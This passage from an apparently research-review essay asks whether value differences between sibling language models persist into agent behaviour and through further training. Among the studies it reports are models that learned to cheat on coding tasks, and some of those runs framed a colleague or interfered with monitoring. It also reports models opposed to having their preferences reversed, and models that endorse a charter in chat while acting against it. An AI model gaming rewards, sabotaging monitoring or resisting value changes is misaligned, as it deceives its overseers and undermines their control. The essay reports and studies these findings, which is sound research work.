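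The best evidence on agents doing tasks comes from *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a set of 4,335 tasks in simulated software environments. Each task sets two values against each other without naming them, and a language model judges how far the agent's actions served each value. When four models were tested on the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, their priorities differed strikingly between the two formats. This is direct evidence against the assumption that the values a model shows in chat carry over when it acts as an agent.

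Dong and colleagues also ran three models in four scaffolds. The table shows their scores for closed-mindedness, a trait from a psychological scale, in two of them: ReAct and Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold.

| Model | ReAct | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.96 | 3.29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.18 | 7.67 |
| Gap | GPT-5.4 higher by 1.78 | Kimi K2.5 higher by 4.38 |

GPT-5.4 appeared to be the more closed-minded of the two agents in ReAct, but the less closed-minded in Codex. This is among the most extreme cases, and chance probably contributed to it, since each value appears in only about 26 tasks on average.

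The researchers overstate the scaffold's influence when they conclude that changing it moves an agent's values about as much as changing the model family does. They compared shifts in single values between scaffolds with differences between models' averages over many values, and averaging shrinks differences. On single values, models can differ greatly within one scaffold. In ReAct, for example, Grok 4.20 scored 3.27 on purity and Gemini 3 Flash scored 8.40. So models do differ as agents, but a difference found in one scaffold may not hold in another.

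The 14 models in the main comparison had similar priorities overall, despite coming from ten families. In one set of 14 everyday values, privacy came last or second to last for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it was third from last. The agents could really be similar, but the tasks may also have made some values easier to act on than others, which would raise or lower those values' scores for every model.

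Instructions could also rearrange an agent's priorities. Dong and colleagues ranked five moral values in an order very different from GPT-5.4's own and gave the ranking to Codex as a "skill", a set of instructions that a scaffold makes available to its agent. GPT-5.4's behaviour then matched the new ranking exactly. The other two models followed their instructions less completely. Priorities that an operator can change so easily don't seem much like goals that an agent would keep from one task to the next.

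### Habits of working

Agents do have stable tendencies of other kinds. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 86 everyday tasks, three times each. The agents could search the web, run code and ask a simulated user questions. When a parent wanted to limit a child's tablet use, for example, Claude asked which device it was, while GPT gave instructions for several devices without asking.

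A language model labelled every run on 23 behavioural axes. One axis is whether the agent asks the user questions before its first answer, after it, both or never. A model's profile is how often its runs receive each label on each axis. On a small sample, the labels agreed with the majority of three human annotators about 84% of the time.

Each model's profile was stable across tasks. Song and colleagues built one profile of each model from a random half of the tasks and another from the remaining half, then matched each profile to the most similar one from the other half. About 90% of the matches paired a model with itself, compared with about 6% expected by chance. This is evidence that working habits generalize across situations, at least across everyday tasks in a single scaffold.

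The models' own descriptions were much less informative. Fourteen of the models answered a multiple-choice question about their typical behaviour on each axis, ten times per question. The answer a model gave most often matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the 23 axes (about 12), compared with 33.3% (about 8) expected by chance. The match rate ranged from 34.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 69.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. A general idea of how AI assistants behave could account for the four extra matches.

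Most of the axes describe ways of working rather than goals. An agent that asks about the tablet and one that covers every device are both trying to help the parent. One axis, what an agent does when it cannot meet all of a user's requirements, is closer to a value. GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and offered an alternative, although their smaller versions did so less consistently. Qwen's models, and especially Google's, more often changed or broke a requirement without making this clear. Being open about such conflicts might be a goal for some agents. To find out, researchers would have to make it harder for an agent to tell the user, for example by setting a deadline or using a form with no space for comments, and see whether it found another way.

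### Styles or goals?

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for traits in records of agents that other people had already run. They analysed 27,803 runs by 80 models in 50 scaffolds, and measured 318 features of how the agents acted and wrote. For each feature they fitted

feature = average + task effect + scaffold effect + model effect + error

and subtracted the task and scaffold effects. This equation has no interaction term. It treats a scaffold as having the same effect on every model, which the closed-mindedness scores suggest is not always true.

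They kept the 79 features that were repeatable within a task, fairly consistent from one task to another, and different between models. Many of these rose and fell together, and a statistical method called factor analysis reduced them to six traits:

| Trait | What a high-scoring agent does |
|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting |
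| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with exclamations such as "Great" |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "not", "never" and "always" |

These are styles of working and writing. "Responsible" is a particularly misleading name, because an agent could thank the user in every message and still delete a failing test. On one programming task, several agents found that a compiler was missing. GPT-5.1 tended to plan once and then run long batches of commands, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 narrated each check. Both were working towards the task's goal.

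A style could indirectly indicate a goal if the two tended to occur together, but the study did not measure which outcomes the agents would choose for themselves. Planful agents succeeded somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.38), so that trait may partly reflect competence. The measure of planfulness also depends on labels that are not very reliable, since a person's labels for what agents were doing at each step agreed only modestly with the labelling model's (a kappa of 0.30).

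The traits barely correlated with the models' scores on a standard self-report personality test, with an average absolute correlation of 0.11. The correlation between the energetic trait and self-reported extraversion was 0.07.

Neither study compares siblings. AgentHabit groups models by product line, such as GPT-5.6 or Claude, and models in one product line may have different base models. Zhao and colleagues excluded task-specific fine-tunes and intermediate checkpoints, some of which could have made a sibling comparison possible.

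The nearest thing to a sibling comparison is a small experiment in which Song and colleagues further trained Google's Gemma 4 12B on runs by Claude Opus 5. They measured how similar two profiles were as

similarity = 1 − average over the axes of ½ · Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

where pₖ and qₖ are how often each model receives label k. If one model asks questions first in 70% of runs and never asks in the rest, while another splits 40% to 60%, their similarity on that axis is 0.7. The two versions of Gemma that resulted, one from imitation and one from preference training, had similarities of 0.908 and 0.932 to the original. Neither became detectably more like Opus. So models with a common origin can keep much the same working habits after fairly light training, but the experiment did not test their goals or the effect of heavier training.

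### Which differences could survive?

A difference between chat models is most likely to carry over to agents if the agent meets the same kind of cue and can respond in the same way. A consistent refusal can meet both conditions. If a user openly asks for something that one sibling model nearly always refuses and the other nearly always provides, the agent must first decide whether to help, much as it would in chat. Agents are more compliant than chat models, but a gap that wide could shrink a lot and still be visible.

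A long task could even widen it. Suppose that a model refuses with probability r each time a step reveals a harmful purpose, and that these decisions are independent. The chance that it completes a task with n such steps is

P(completes) = (1 − r)ⁿ

If one step reveals the task's purpose, a sibling that refuses 40% of the time completes the task 60% of the time, and one that refuses 10% of the time completes it 90% of the time. If five steps reveal it, they complete the task 8% and 59% of the time. If the scaffold divides the work so that no step reveals the purpose, both siblings always complete the task. The same gap in chat refusals could therefore lead to a large difference between agents or to none.

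Differences in openness might also carry over to agents. In Kocielnik and colleagues' study, what models said about being honest about their confidence still predicted their behaviour in a separate conversation, and AgentHabit found consistent differences in how openly agents handled impossible requests. Nobody has yet measured both honesty about confidence in chat and openness about impossible requests in agents for the same pair of sibling models.

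A preference between outcomes could affect choices that the task leaves open. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, for example, models kept trying to pay recipients they preferred. Such a preference is less likely to affect how well an agent does its assigned work, because Slama and colleagues found no such effect on longer tasks with tools.

Small gaps in questionnaire scores probably won't carry over to agents. Contreras found that a new question format was enough to reorder models even in chat, and moving to an agent changes much more than the format. It is also doubtful that rankings of abstract values will carry over, because Dong and colleagues found that they changed between multiple choice and action. Differences in sycophancy are no more likely to, since a scaffold can make one model more sycophantic and another less. A difference in hedging might persist in an agent's written reports,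 but two agents can word a report differently after taking the same actions.

Sibling models that answer almost identically in chat could also behave very differently as agents if scaffolds affect them in different ways.

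## Would training for greater capability keep today's values?

Even if a difference between two sibling models carries over from chat to agents, further training could change the dispositions they have now. Developers will train future agents for much longer, mostly by reinforcement learning on hard tasks. Today's models may also have no goals for their successors to inherit.

### Do present agents have goals to pass on?

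The grid-world agent that fetched a key to open a locked door ran on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. In further tests, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that the agent chose worse moves as the grids got larger and had more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no detectable difference, so the agent seems to have responded to the task rather than incidental features of the layout.

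The researchers also examined the network's internal activity with probes, small programs that learn to predict some fact from that activity. The probes recovered a rough map, including the positions of the agent and its target, and several of the moves the agent was planning. After the model reasoned, its activity contained less information about the general layout and more about the next move.

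The prompt gave the agent its target, but one result looks slightly more like the agent having a goal of its own. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. However, the prompt explained what keys were for, which may have caused this distraction.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for internal states that form before an action, last until it is finished and leave open how it is carried out. They gave a Qwen coding model lists of two to four subtasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads (parts of the network that fetch information from earlier text) whose output indicated the next subtask. Three tokens before the model began the code for a subtask, they could turn this output into an accurate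 description of the subtask about 90% of the time. When they copied the output into an unfinished program in another programming language, the model usually carried out the same subtask with different code.

The signal lasted while the model wrote the code, although this kind of network cannot carry an internal state forward across many tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps re-reading the task in its prompt, compares it with the work done so far, and works on whatever remains. When they changed what these heads read from the task description, the model switched to a different subtask. They also note that models of this size do not reliably keep pursuing a goal when they meet unexpected obstacles, and such persistence is part of what having a goal means here.

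The re-reading account would explain a failure in a guessing game. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, told models to choose one of ten numbers secretly and then answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which number it had chosen. The number changed at least once in nearly every game. GPT-4o's number changed on 43% of turns, and its choice also changed, less often, when it chose an animal or an object. The models kept to their choice only when the conversation stated it. They had nowhere private to write it down, so perhaps they never made a choice and only answered as if they had. An agent that can keep notes would avoid this problem by writing its choice down.

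All three studies gave the model its task in the prompt. If a model re-reads its goal from the prompt, its goal will change when the prompt does, and sibling models would inherit a skill at pursuing goals rather than any particular goal. But a model could still have goals of its own. The network uses the same parameters at every token, so if training had stored a goal in them, the model would not need to carry it forward from one token to the next or write it down. To find such a goal, researchers have to see what a model does when its instructions leave the choice open.

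In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues let 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they had chosen. When tedious and creative jobs were matched for output length, the models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious job, such as sorting words, than of a creative one, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Developers have no obvious reason to train a dislike of tedious work, so Wang and colleagues suggest that it emerged unintentionally. Successor models could inherit such dispositions, but these are only weak evidence of goals, because the models faced no obstacles to doing the tasks they preferred and the study could not compare them with their base models.

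### Replaced, amplified or left in place

Long reinforcement learning could affect an existing disposition in three ways. It could replace the disposition, either because a different one earns more reward or because changes made for another purpose overwrite it. It could amplify the disposition if the disposition helps the model earn reward. If the disposition has no effect on reward, training could leave it in place and add new skills.

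| Effect of long training | Siblings that receive the same further training | Siblings that receive different further training |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces old dispositions | Become alike, whatever they answered before | Differ according to their new training |
| Amplifies some of them | Small differences grow, at least for a while | Differ in whichever tendencies each training rewarded |
| Leaves them in place | Differ about as much as now, and keep what they both got from the base | Keep their old differences and may gain new ones |

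A simple model shows how these are related. Suppose that a sibling behaves in some way with probability p, and that further training multiplies the odds of this behaviour by k. The new probability, p′, satisfies

p′ / (1 − p′) = k · p / (1 − p)

Suppose one sibling model cheats on 1% of tasks and the other on 10%. If cheating makes no difference to reward, training leaves the odds of cheating unchanged (k = 1). If training multiplies the odds by 10, the siblings cheat on 9% and 53% of tasks, and the gap grows from 9 points to about 43. If it multiplies them by 1,000, they cheat on 91% and 99%, and the gap shrinks to about 8 points. The same training can amplify a difference and later shrink it, so an experiment that stopped halfway would give the wrong impression of the final result. Real training is more complicated, because rewarding one behaviour often changes others.

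### What survives from pretraining

Text about AI in a model's pretraining data can affect its answers even after post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus many synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

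Each model then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. In one, the model was designing its successor and could make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. On topics that the synthetic documents covered, the base model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for the model whose training text contained little about AI, 51% for the one also trained on documents about badly behaved AIs, and 9% for the one also trained on documents about well-behaved AIs.

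All four models then received the same imitation and preference training. With a system prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text now chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the one that had read about well-behaved AIs stayed at 9%. The model that had read about badly behaved AIs started out worse than the ordinary-text model but did better after post-training. The researchers think that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier for post-training to target. A difference between two base models can therefore persist or reverse after post-training.

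Tice and colleagues also tested whether the differences would survive further fine-tuning. The differences survived when the new data were harmless multiple-choice questions and Python programming. But all four models became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on bad medical, risky financial or reckless sports advice, and none of the four kinds of pretraining protected them consistently.

These four models had different pretraining and the same post-training, so they are not siblings, which share a base model. But the results suggest that siblings would share a tendency from their base unless later training pushed against it. Harmful fine-tuning of just one sibling could be enough to make them differ. The study did not include long reinforcement learning, so it provides little evidence about the effects of such training. It also used simple two-option questions and trained each model only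 once, because a single run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip.

Signs inside the network also suggest that some early dispositions survive. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined directions in a network's internal activity that push the model towards a character trait when added to that activity. Directions extracted early in pretraining still worked on the fully post-trained model. Preference training suppressed the traits most, and reinforcement learning suppressed them only slightly further. This shows that a post-trained model can still express an old trait when researchers push it to, but not that it often would on its own.

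Reinforcement learning does gradually change the network. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked which features, or recurring patterns of internal activity, were active during training. Overlap with the base model, calculated as the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in at least one, fell smoothly from 1 to 0.716. The largest changes were in the network's last layers. Most of the base model's features were still in use, but overlap doesn't measure whether the features that changed are related to values.

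### When a little later training wins

A small amount of conflicting data can override a motive that a model learned earlier. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied midtraining, which here means training a base model on further documents before post-training to shape its values. The researchers trained copies of one large base model on different documents about dispatchers, who assign ships to trade routes. In one copy's documents the dispatchers followed a fairness charter, and in another's they maximised profit.

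Both copies then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. In test cases where the two conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. The later training was identical for both copies and compatible with either motive, so it left the difference between them in place.

Then the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive. The first copy now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit 46% of the time. In chat, though, the first copy still described and endorsed the charter about as often as it had without the conflicting examples, so a questionnaire would have missed the change in behaviour.

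Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on another model, even though the tasks again favoured neither motive. After imitation training, a version that had read about the charter followed it 34% more often than one that had not. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8%, and both versions usually chose profit. When the model reasoned in writing, reinforcement learning reduced the charter's influence only slightly, but the model sometimes quoted the charter and then chose profit.

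So two sibling models could keep giving different answers about their values after further training has made them act alike. It is unclear how far this applies to values that a developer has worked hard to instil, because Baines and colleagues taught their models a fictional charter and used lighter post-training than a leading developer would.

### Does rewarding one bad habit create a bad character?

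Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also behaved in misaligned ways in unrelated tests. If this happens generally, long training could turn a narrow habit into something more like a goal.

Two later attempts to produce this effect had mixed results. In one, researchers rewarded two models with different bases, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 (from the Chinese company Moonshot), for cheating on varied coding tasks. Both models learned to cheat, cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, and sought reward more often than before, but neither became broadly misaligned. Their scores stayed near zero on tests of sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and pretending to be aligned, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training.

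The researchers think that the models learned a collection of useful tricks and a mild tendency to use them, rather than a general drive for reward. A model with such a drive should have looked hard for ways to cheat in any new setting. The two models often gave up after one idea, and they cheated most on tasks that resembled their training. Longer or better training might have produced a stronger drive. Both models could become broadly misaligned, and did when the researchers trained them to imitate harmful answers.

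This looks like amplification of a narrow habit. GPT-OSS started with a stronger tendency to cheat and was easier to train to cheat, as the odds model would predict, although good training settings were also harder to find for Kimi. Two models with different bases can also acquire the same habit from similar rewards, so if two siblings both cheated after such training, that would not be evidence that they had inherited cheating from their base.

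In the other attempt, the UK AI Security Institute used open models to reproduce Anthropic's experiment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) found some broad misalignment, but it varied across models, tests and seeds. In one version of the experiment, models first read documents about cheating and then could cheat in training. Both sizes of OLMo 3 learned to cheat, but neither size of GPT-OSS did.

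| Model and seed | Framed a colleague | Interfered with monitoring | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, seed 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B, seed 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| OLMo 3 32B, seed 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| OLMo 3 32B, seed 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The averages for two seeds of the same model are close, but their results on individual tests differ more. With 100 answers per run, a gap of 26 points would be almost four times its standard error, although a gap of 6 points could easily be chance. For most runs, the researchers chose by hand which checkpoint to test, which may have added to the variation. Still, someone who compared the two 7B runs without knowing their history might well conclude that they were trained with different recipes.

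### How much can two runs of one recipe differ?

Two seeds are too few to measure this variation well. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) ran the same training recipe 20 times on a small Qwen model. The model first learned by imitation to admit when it failed. It then learned to solve arithmetic puzzles by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct solutions but not honesty about failed ones.

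The 20 models ended up about equally good at the puzzles, with success rates between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. If the results follow a bell curve, a range that wide among 20 runs implies a standard deviation of about 17 points, and two runs picked at random would differ by about 20 points on average. The same experiment on a small OLMo model gave a wider range, from 7% to 90%.

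Very small differences in training were enough to cause this divergence. Feng and colleagues kept the seed and the data the same and changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects tiny rounding errors. The share of failures that the models admitted still ranged from 19% to 85%. They also made ten copies of a half-trained model and continued training each one with different random sampling. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the copies admitted between 11% and 88% of failures. Models can therefore diverge late in training even if they shared all their earlier training.

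Reinforcement learning hardly changed the average share of its failures that the model admitted, which went from 68% to 63%. In individual runs, however, the share often changed a great deal, rising in half of them and falling in the other half. A disposition that training doesn't reward may drift at random instead of persisting.

Feng and colleagues confirmed this with a phrase unrelated to failure, "Thanks for the question." Whether its use stayed consistent depended on how clearly the training had specified when to use it. When the training data contained the phrase without any rule for its use, its frequency later ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of the 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

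Hubinger, who co-wrote the study, expected misaligned goals to be much the same in every training run. The results don't refute him, because admitting failure is a habit rather than a goal, and most of these models were tiny. A goal that guided an agent through every task would constantly affect its reward, so training might fix it much more firmly than a habit that has no effect on reward. But if several goals would earn the same reward, as the argument for random goals assumes, training would not determine which of them the agent learns, and the study suggests that traits reward doesn't determine can vary greatly between runs.

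The variation also makes sibling comparisons harder to interpret. If one released model admits 40% of its failures and its sibling admits 60%, the gap is no larger than expected between two runs of the same training recipe. Developers could reduce this variation. When Feng and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from its starting behaviour on failed attempts, the runs became much more alike, though the small models became somewhat worse at solving puzzles.

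### Do capable models come to prefer the same things?

Siblings could also end up with similar goals because capable models in general do. A sign of this would be utility convergence, Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable models have more similar preferences. More capable models also had more coherent preferences, and the value they placed on a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

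To compare two models, they treated each one's fitted utilities as a list of numbers, u and v, and calculated the cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ uᵢvᵢ / √(Σ uᵢ² · Σ vᵢ²)

The cosine similarity between two models' lists of utilities is 1 when the lists are proportional to each other and 0 when they are unrelated. Models with a high similarity can still have important disagreements. If two models each assign a utility of 1 or −1 to each of 500 outcomes, and they agree on 490 and disagree on the other 10, their similarity is (490 − 10) / 500 = 0.96. Those 10 outcomes could be the ones that determine whether the models conflict.

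Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more opposed to outcomes in which their preferences would later be reversed. An agent that acted on this opposition might try to protect its values from further training, which would make them more likely to last. However, the models were answering questions about hypothetical outcomes, and the researchers say the answers do not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

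Later work has challenged the claim that preferences become more coherent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one when the alternative is the same. On average, models passed this test for only 59.5% of the combinations of an outcome and an alternative, and the larger versions of GPT-5.4 were not consistently better:

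| Version of GPT-5.4 | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped more than size did. A model fails the test if there is even one small dip in the six steps between versions. If each step independently goes the right way with probability q, a model passes with probability q⁶, so a pass rate of 59.5% corresponds to a q of about 0.92. A model can also pass by ignoring the differences between versions, because a flat line has no dips. Since the test is so strict, the low scores are compatible with a broadly consistent ranking, which the models' choices did usually follow. But they are good evidence that the fitted utilities are not precise.

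Measured values also depend on how the question is worded. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it valued one atheist's life as much as 5.9 Christian lives. When a critic reworded the choices to state who would die as well as who would live, the figure fell to 1.4. Some of the structure in fitted utilities may therefore come from what the question leaves out. Zhou and Ackerman found that even utilities that predict a model's choices very well can fail to motivate it to do better work.

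Wang and colleagues made models start on the tasks they chose, so the results are a better guide to behaviour. More capable models again had fewer cycles in their preferences among questions to answer. For tasks from real occupations, though, that trend largely disappeared when the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured whichever option came first or second. The models also agreed less about these tasks. The typical correlation between two models' preferences was 0.79 for types of question but only about 0.5 to 0.6 for industries to work in, with several pairs close to zero.

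The contrast was sharper when the models could choose what to do. Asked to write about anything, they mostly produced the same kind of essay, and another model labelled 84% of the essays "contemplative". When they had a web browser and a command line, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Models that look alike in text may therefore differ more as agents. None of this compared siblings. Each session with tools also lasted at most ten turns, so it is unclear whether the models would have kept doing these things for longer.

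### How far ahead are the systems in question?

Most of the evidence about siblings comes from models far less capable than today's leading agents. Wang and colleagues ranked their 20 models on an index of general capability. Llama 3.1 8B, whose base model was used to make many of the siblings in the other studies, came last with 12, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57. Developers have released stronger models since. The models that Tice and colleagues trained could not work as agents.

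The gap matters because some preferences changed with capability. More capable models were more averse to tedious work, used tools more in their free time and explored more topics in a session. Preferences among occupational tasks also tended to be similar within the group of strong models and within the group of weak ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that some preferences may emerge only as models become more capable, or that strong and weak models are trained differently. In either case, comparing two small models from the same family could miss the preferences that matter most in their successors, because neither model has them yet.

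## How much should survey differences change our beliefs?

Every step in the inference from survey answers to future goals is doubtful, but the answers can still be useful evidence. How much a difference between sibling models should change our beliefs depends on how often they would answer differently even if their successors were going to share the same goals.

### The likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that the successors of two siblings will share goals, and then learns that the siblings answer a survey differently. The likelihood ratio compares how probable that observation is under the two hypotheses:

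likelihood ratio = P(answers differ, if the successors do not share goals) / P(answers differ, if they do)

By Bayes' theorem, the odds against shared goals after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A 50% belief means odds of 1. The table uses invented figures for two views of how closely survey answers follow goals.

| | Answers follow goals loosely | Answers follow goals closely |
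|---|---|---|
| Chance that answers differ if successors share goals | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chance that answers differ if they do not | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Likelihood ratio of a difference | 1.125 | 7 |
| Belief in shared goals after a difference | 47% | 12.5% |
| Belief in shared goals after a match | 67% | 75% |

With the loose figures, the odds against shared goals rise from 1 to 1.125, so the probability of shared goals falls from 50% to 1 / (1 + 1.125), or about 47%. With the close figures, the odds rise to 7 and the probability falls to 12.5%. Someone who began with a 90% probability of shared goals, perhaps persuaded by Hubinger's argument, would end at about 89% with the loose figures or 56% with the close ones.

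The two opinions differ mostly on how often siblings would answer differently even if their successors will share goals. The evidence favours the loose figures, which assume they often would. Changing the training recipe easily changes how models refuse and hedge, and Feng and colleagues found wide gaps in honesty even between runs of one recipe. Nobody knows whether those models would have developed into agents with the same goals. But if tiny accidents of training can produce gaps that wide, a gap between two siblings is not very surprising, whether or not their successors will share goals.

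The last row of the table follows from the same figures. An essay in Read the Sequences, a collection on reasoning, explains that a belief held before an observation is the average of the beliefs each possible result would lead to, weighted by how likely each result is. With the loose figures, the answers differ 85% of the time and match 15% of the time, and 0.85 × 47% + 0.15 × 67% is 50%. So anyone who would lower their belief in shared goals after seeing a difference has to raise it after seeing a match. Here a match would change the belief more, by 17 percentage points rather than 3, because it is less likely.

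A difference shouldn't change our beliefs more just because it is surprising. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, James Hawthorne points out that evidence distinguishes two hypotheses only through the ratio of its probabilities under them. If a surprising result had a probability of 0.008 with shared goals and 0.009 without them, the ratio would still be 1.125. Hardly anyone would have predicted that Hermes 3 would give way on the peanut-cookie story while Meta's Instruct model barely moved, but this would have been just as hard to predict for sibling models with different goals.

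The probabilities are a matter of judgement. Some statisticians, known as likelihoodists, accept a likelihood ratio only when each hypothesis implies a definite probability for the data, as "this coin lands heads 65% of the time" does. "The successors will share goals" implies no definite probability for today's survey answers, so a likelihoodist would not do this calculation. The classical school of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson rejects this account of evidence altogether, as Hawthorne notes. The calculation can still help two people find where they disagree, because they can compare the figures each would put in the table.

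The ratios for separate differences can be multiplied together only if the differences are independent once we know whether the successors share goals. If two siblings differed on 100 values and each difference had a ratio of 1.125, multiplying them all would give odds of about 130,000 to 1 against shared goals. But one habit, such as caution, can shift a hundred value scores together, so the differences are far from independent. And however many questions we ask, even a perfect survey would show only that the siblings have different dispositions in chat. We would still have to judge how often such siblings have successors with different goals.

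### A chain of weak correlations

The same problem appears when the links are correlations. Let X be a model's questionnaire score, Y its behaviour in chat, and Z how strongly an agent built on the model pursues a matching goal. X correlates with Y at a, and Y with Z at b. The essay *when is correlation transitive* works out what this implies for X and Z. Rescale all three to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then split X and Z into a part that follows Y and a remainder that does not:

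X = aY + √(1 − a²) · U

Z = bY + √(1 − b²) · V

The remainders U and V are on the same scale, and neither correlates with Y. Multiplying the two lines together and averaging gives

correlation of X and Z = ab + d · √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

where d is the correlation between U and V. If X bears on Z only through Y, the remainders have nothing to do with each other, d is 0 and the correlation is ab. Otherwise d could be anything from −1 to 1, so the correlation can lie anywhere within ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

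We can use 0.09 for a, the average correlation Contreras found between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings of their chat replies. Nobody has measured b, so we will assume it is 0.5, which would be a strong link by the standards of this field. Then ab is 0.045. If the quantities follow bell curves, learning that one of two models scored higher on the questionnaire would raise the probability that it has the stronger goal from 50% to about 51.4%.

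Improving the second link would not help much, because even if chat behaviour predicted the goal perfectly, the correlation through chat could not exceed 0.09. A third link from present agents to future ones, also at 0.5, would reduce the correlation from 0.045 to about 0.02. The confidence interval for the first link, a, runs from −0.07 to 0.18, which puts the product ab between −0.035 and 0.09. The figure for siblings is also uncertain.

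All of this assumes that chat behaviour is the only route from survey to goal. Without that assumption, the possible range is

0.045 ± √(0.9919 × 0.75) ≈ −0.82 to 0.91

Surveys could still be informative about goals despite the low figure of 0.09. If developers train models on written specifications, each model might learn both to recite its specification in surveys and to pursue it in long tasks. Ordinary chat requests might hardly touch on the subject. Survey answers and goals would then be related in a way that chat behaviour doesn't reveal, and if d were 0.3, the overall correlation would be about 0.30. A developer might instead notice an unwanted goal in its agents and train the model hard to disavow it. If that were common, d would be negative, and at −0.3 the overall correlation would be about −0.21.

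Without knowledge of that kind, ab is the sensible guess for the correlation between X and Z. *when is correlation transitive* proves that if the three variables are random directions in a space of many dimensions, with only a and b fixed, this correlation averages exactly ab. It is guaranteed to be positive, though, only if a² + b² exceeds 1. With a at 0.09, b would have to be above 0.996.

In real data, the correlation between two measures can differ from the product of their correlations with a third. On responsiveness, Contreras found correlations of 0.53 between self-descriptions and ratings by language models, and 0.59 between those ratings and people's. The product is 0.31, but self-descriptions and people's ratings correlated at only 0.18. With 25 models, the difference could easily be chance. The sign can also differ. In the baseball figures in Significance's *correlation and causation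 explained*, base hits correlated at 0.526 with a second statistic, which correlated at 0.293 with home runs, yet base hits and home runs correlated at −0.096, possibly because of one unusual player.

A commenter on the correlation essay noted that two variables that each correlate with a third often correlate with each other when the third passes an influence from one to the other or causes both. They need not when the third is an effect of both. Polite chat behaviour, for example, might come partly from trained manners and partly from a goal of pleasing the user. If manners also drive the survey answers but have no connection with the goal, both the answers and the goal will correlate with politeness, but we will still learn nothing about the goal from the answers.

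### Post-training can separate siblings

Even so, the surveys show that post-training can make two models that began with identical parameters behave differently. This holds whether or not the questionnaire is valid, because answering a questionnaire is itself behaviour. The difference in behaviour refutes the view that a common base fixes everything a model does.

But few people believe that. The more serious possibility is that post-training changes a model's manners but not its goals. Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone gives a 10% chance that post-training changes neither, 40% that it changes only manners, and 50% that it changes both. The successors share goals in the first two cases, so the belief in shared goals starts at 50%. A survey difference rules out the first case, which lowers the belief to 40/90, or 44%. Anyone who already knew that siblings can answer differently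 had ruled out that case before seeing the survey, so another example does not change their belief.

The dispatcher experiment by Baines and colleagues is better evidence that models can have different motives, because it separated copies of one base model by motive. But a little conflicting training overrode even those motives.

The kind of post-training also matters. Across 29 training lineages, Huang and Cai found that a base model's pattern of giving way removed a median of only 3% of the remaining error in predicting the released model's pattern. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base were the exception. If future agents get their goals from that kind of training, the gap between Tülu 3 and Hermes 3 is a poor guide to how much those goals will differ.

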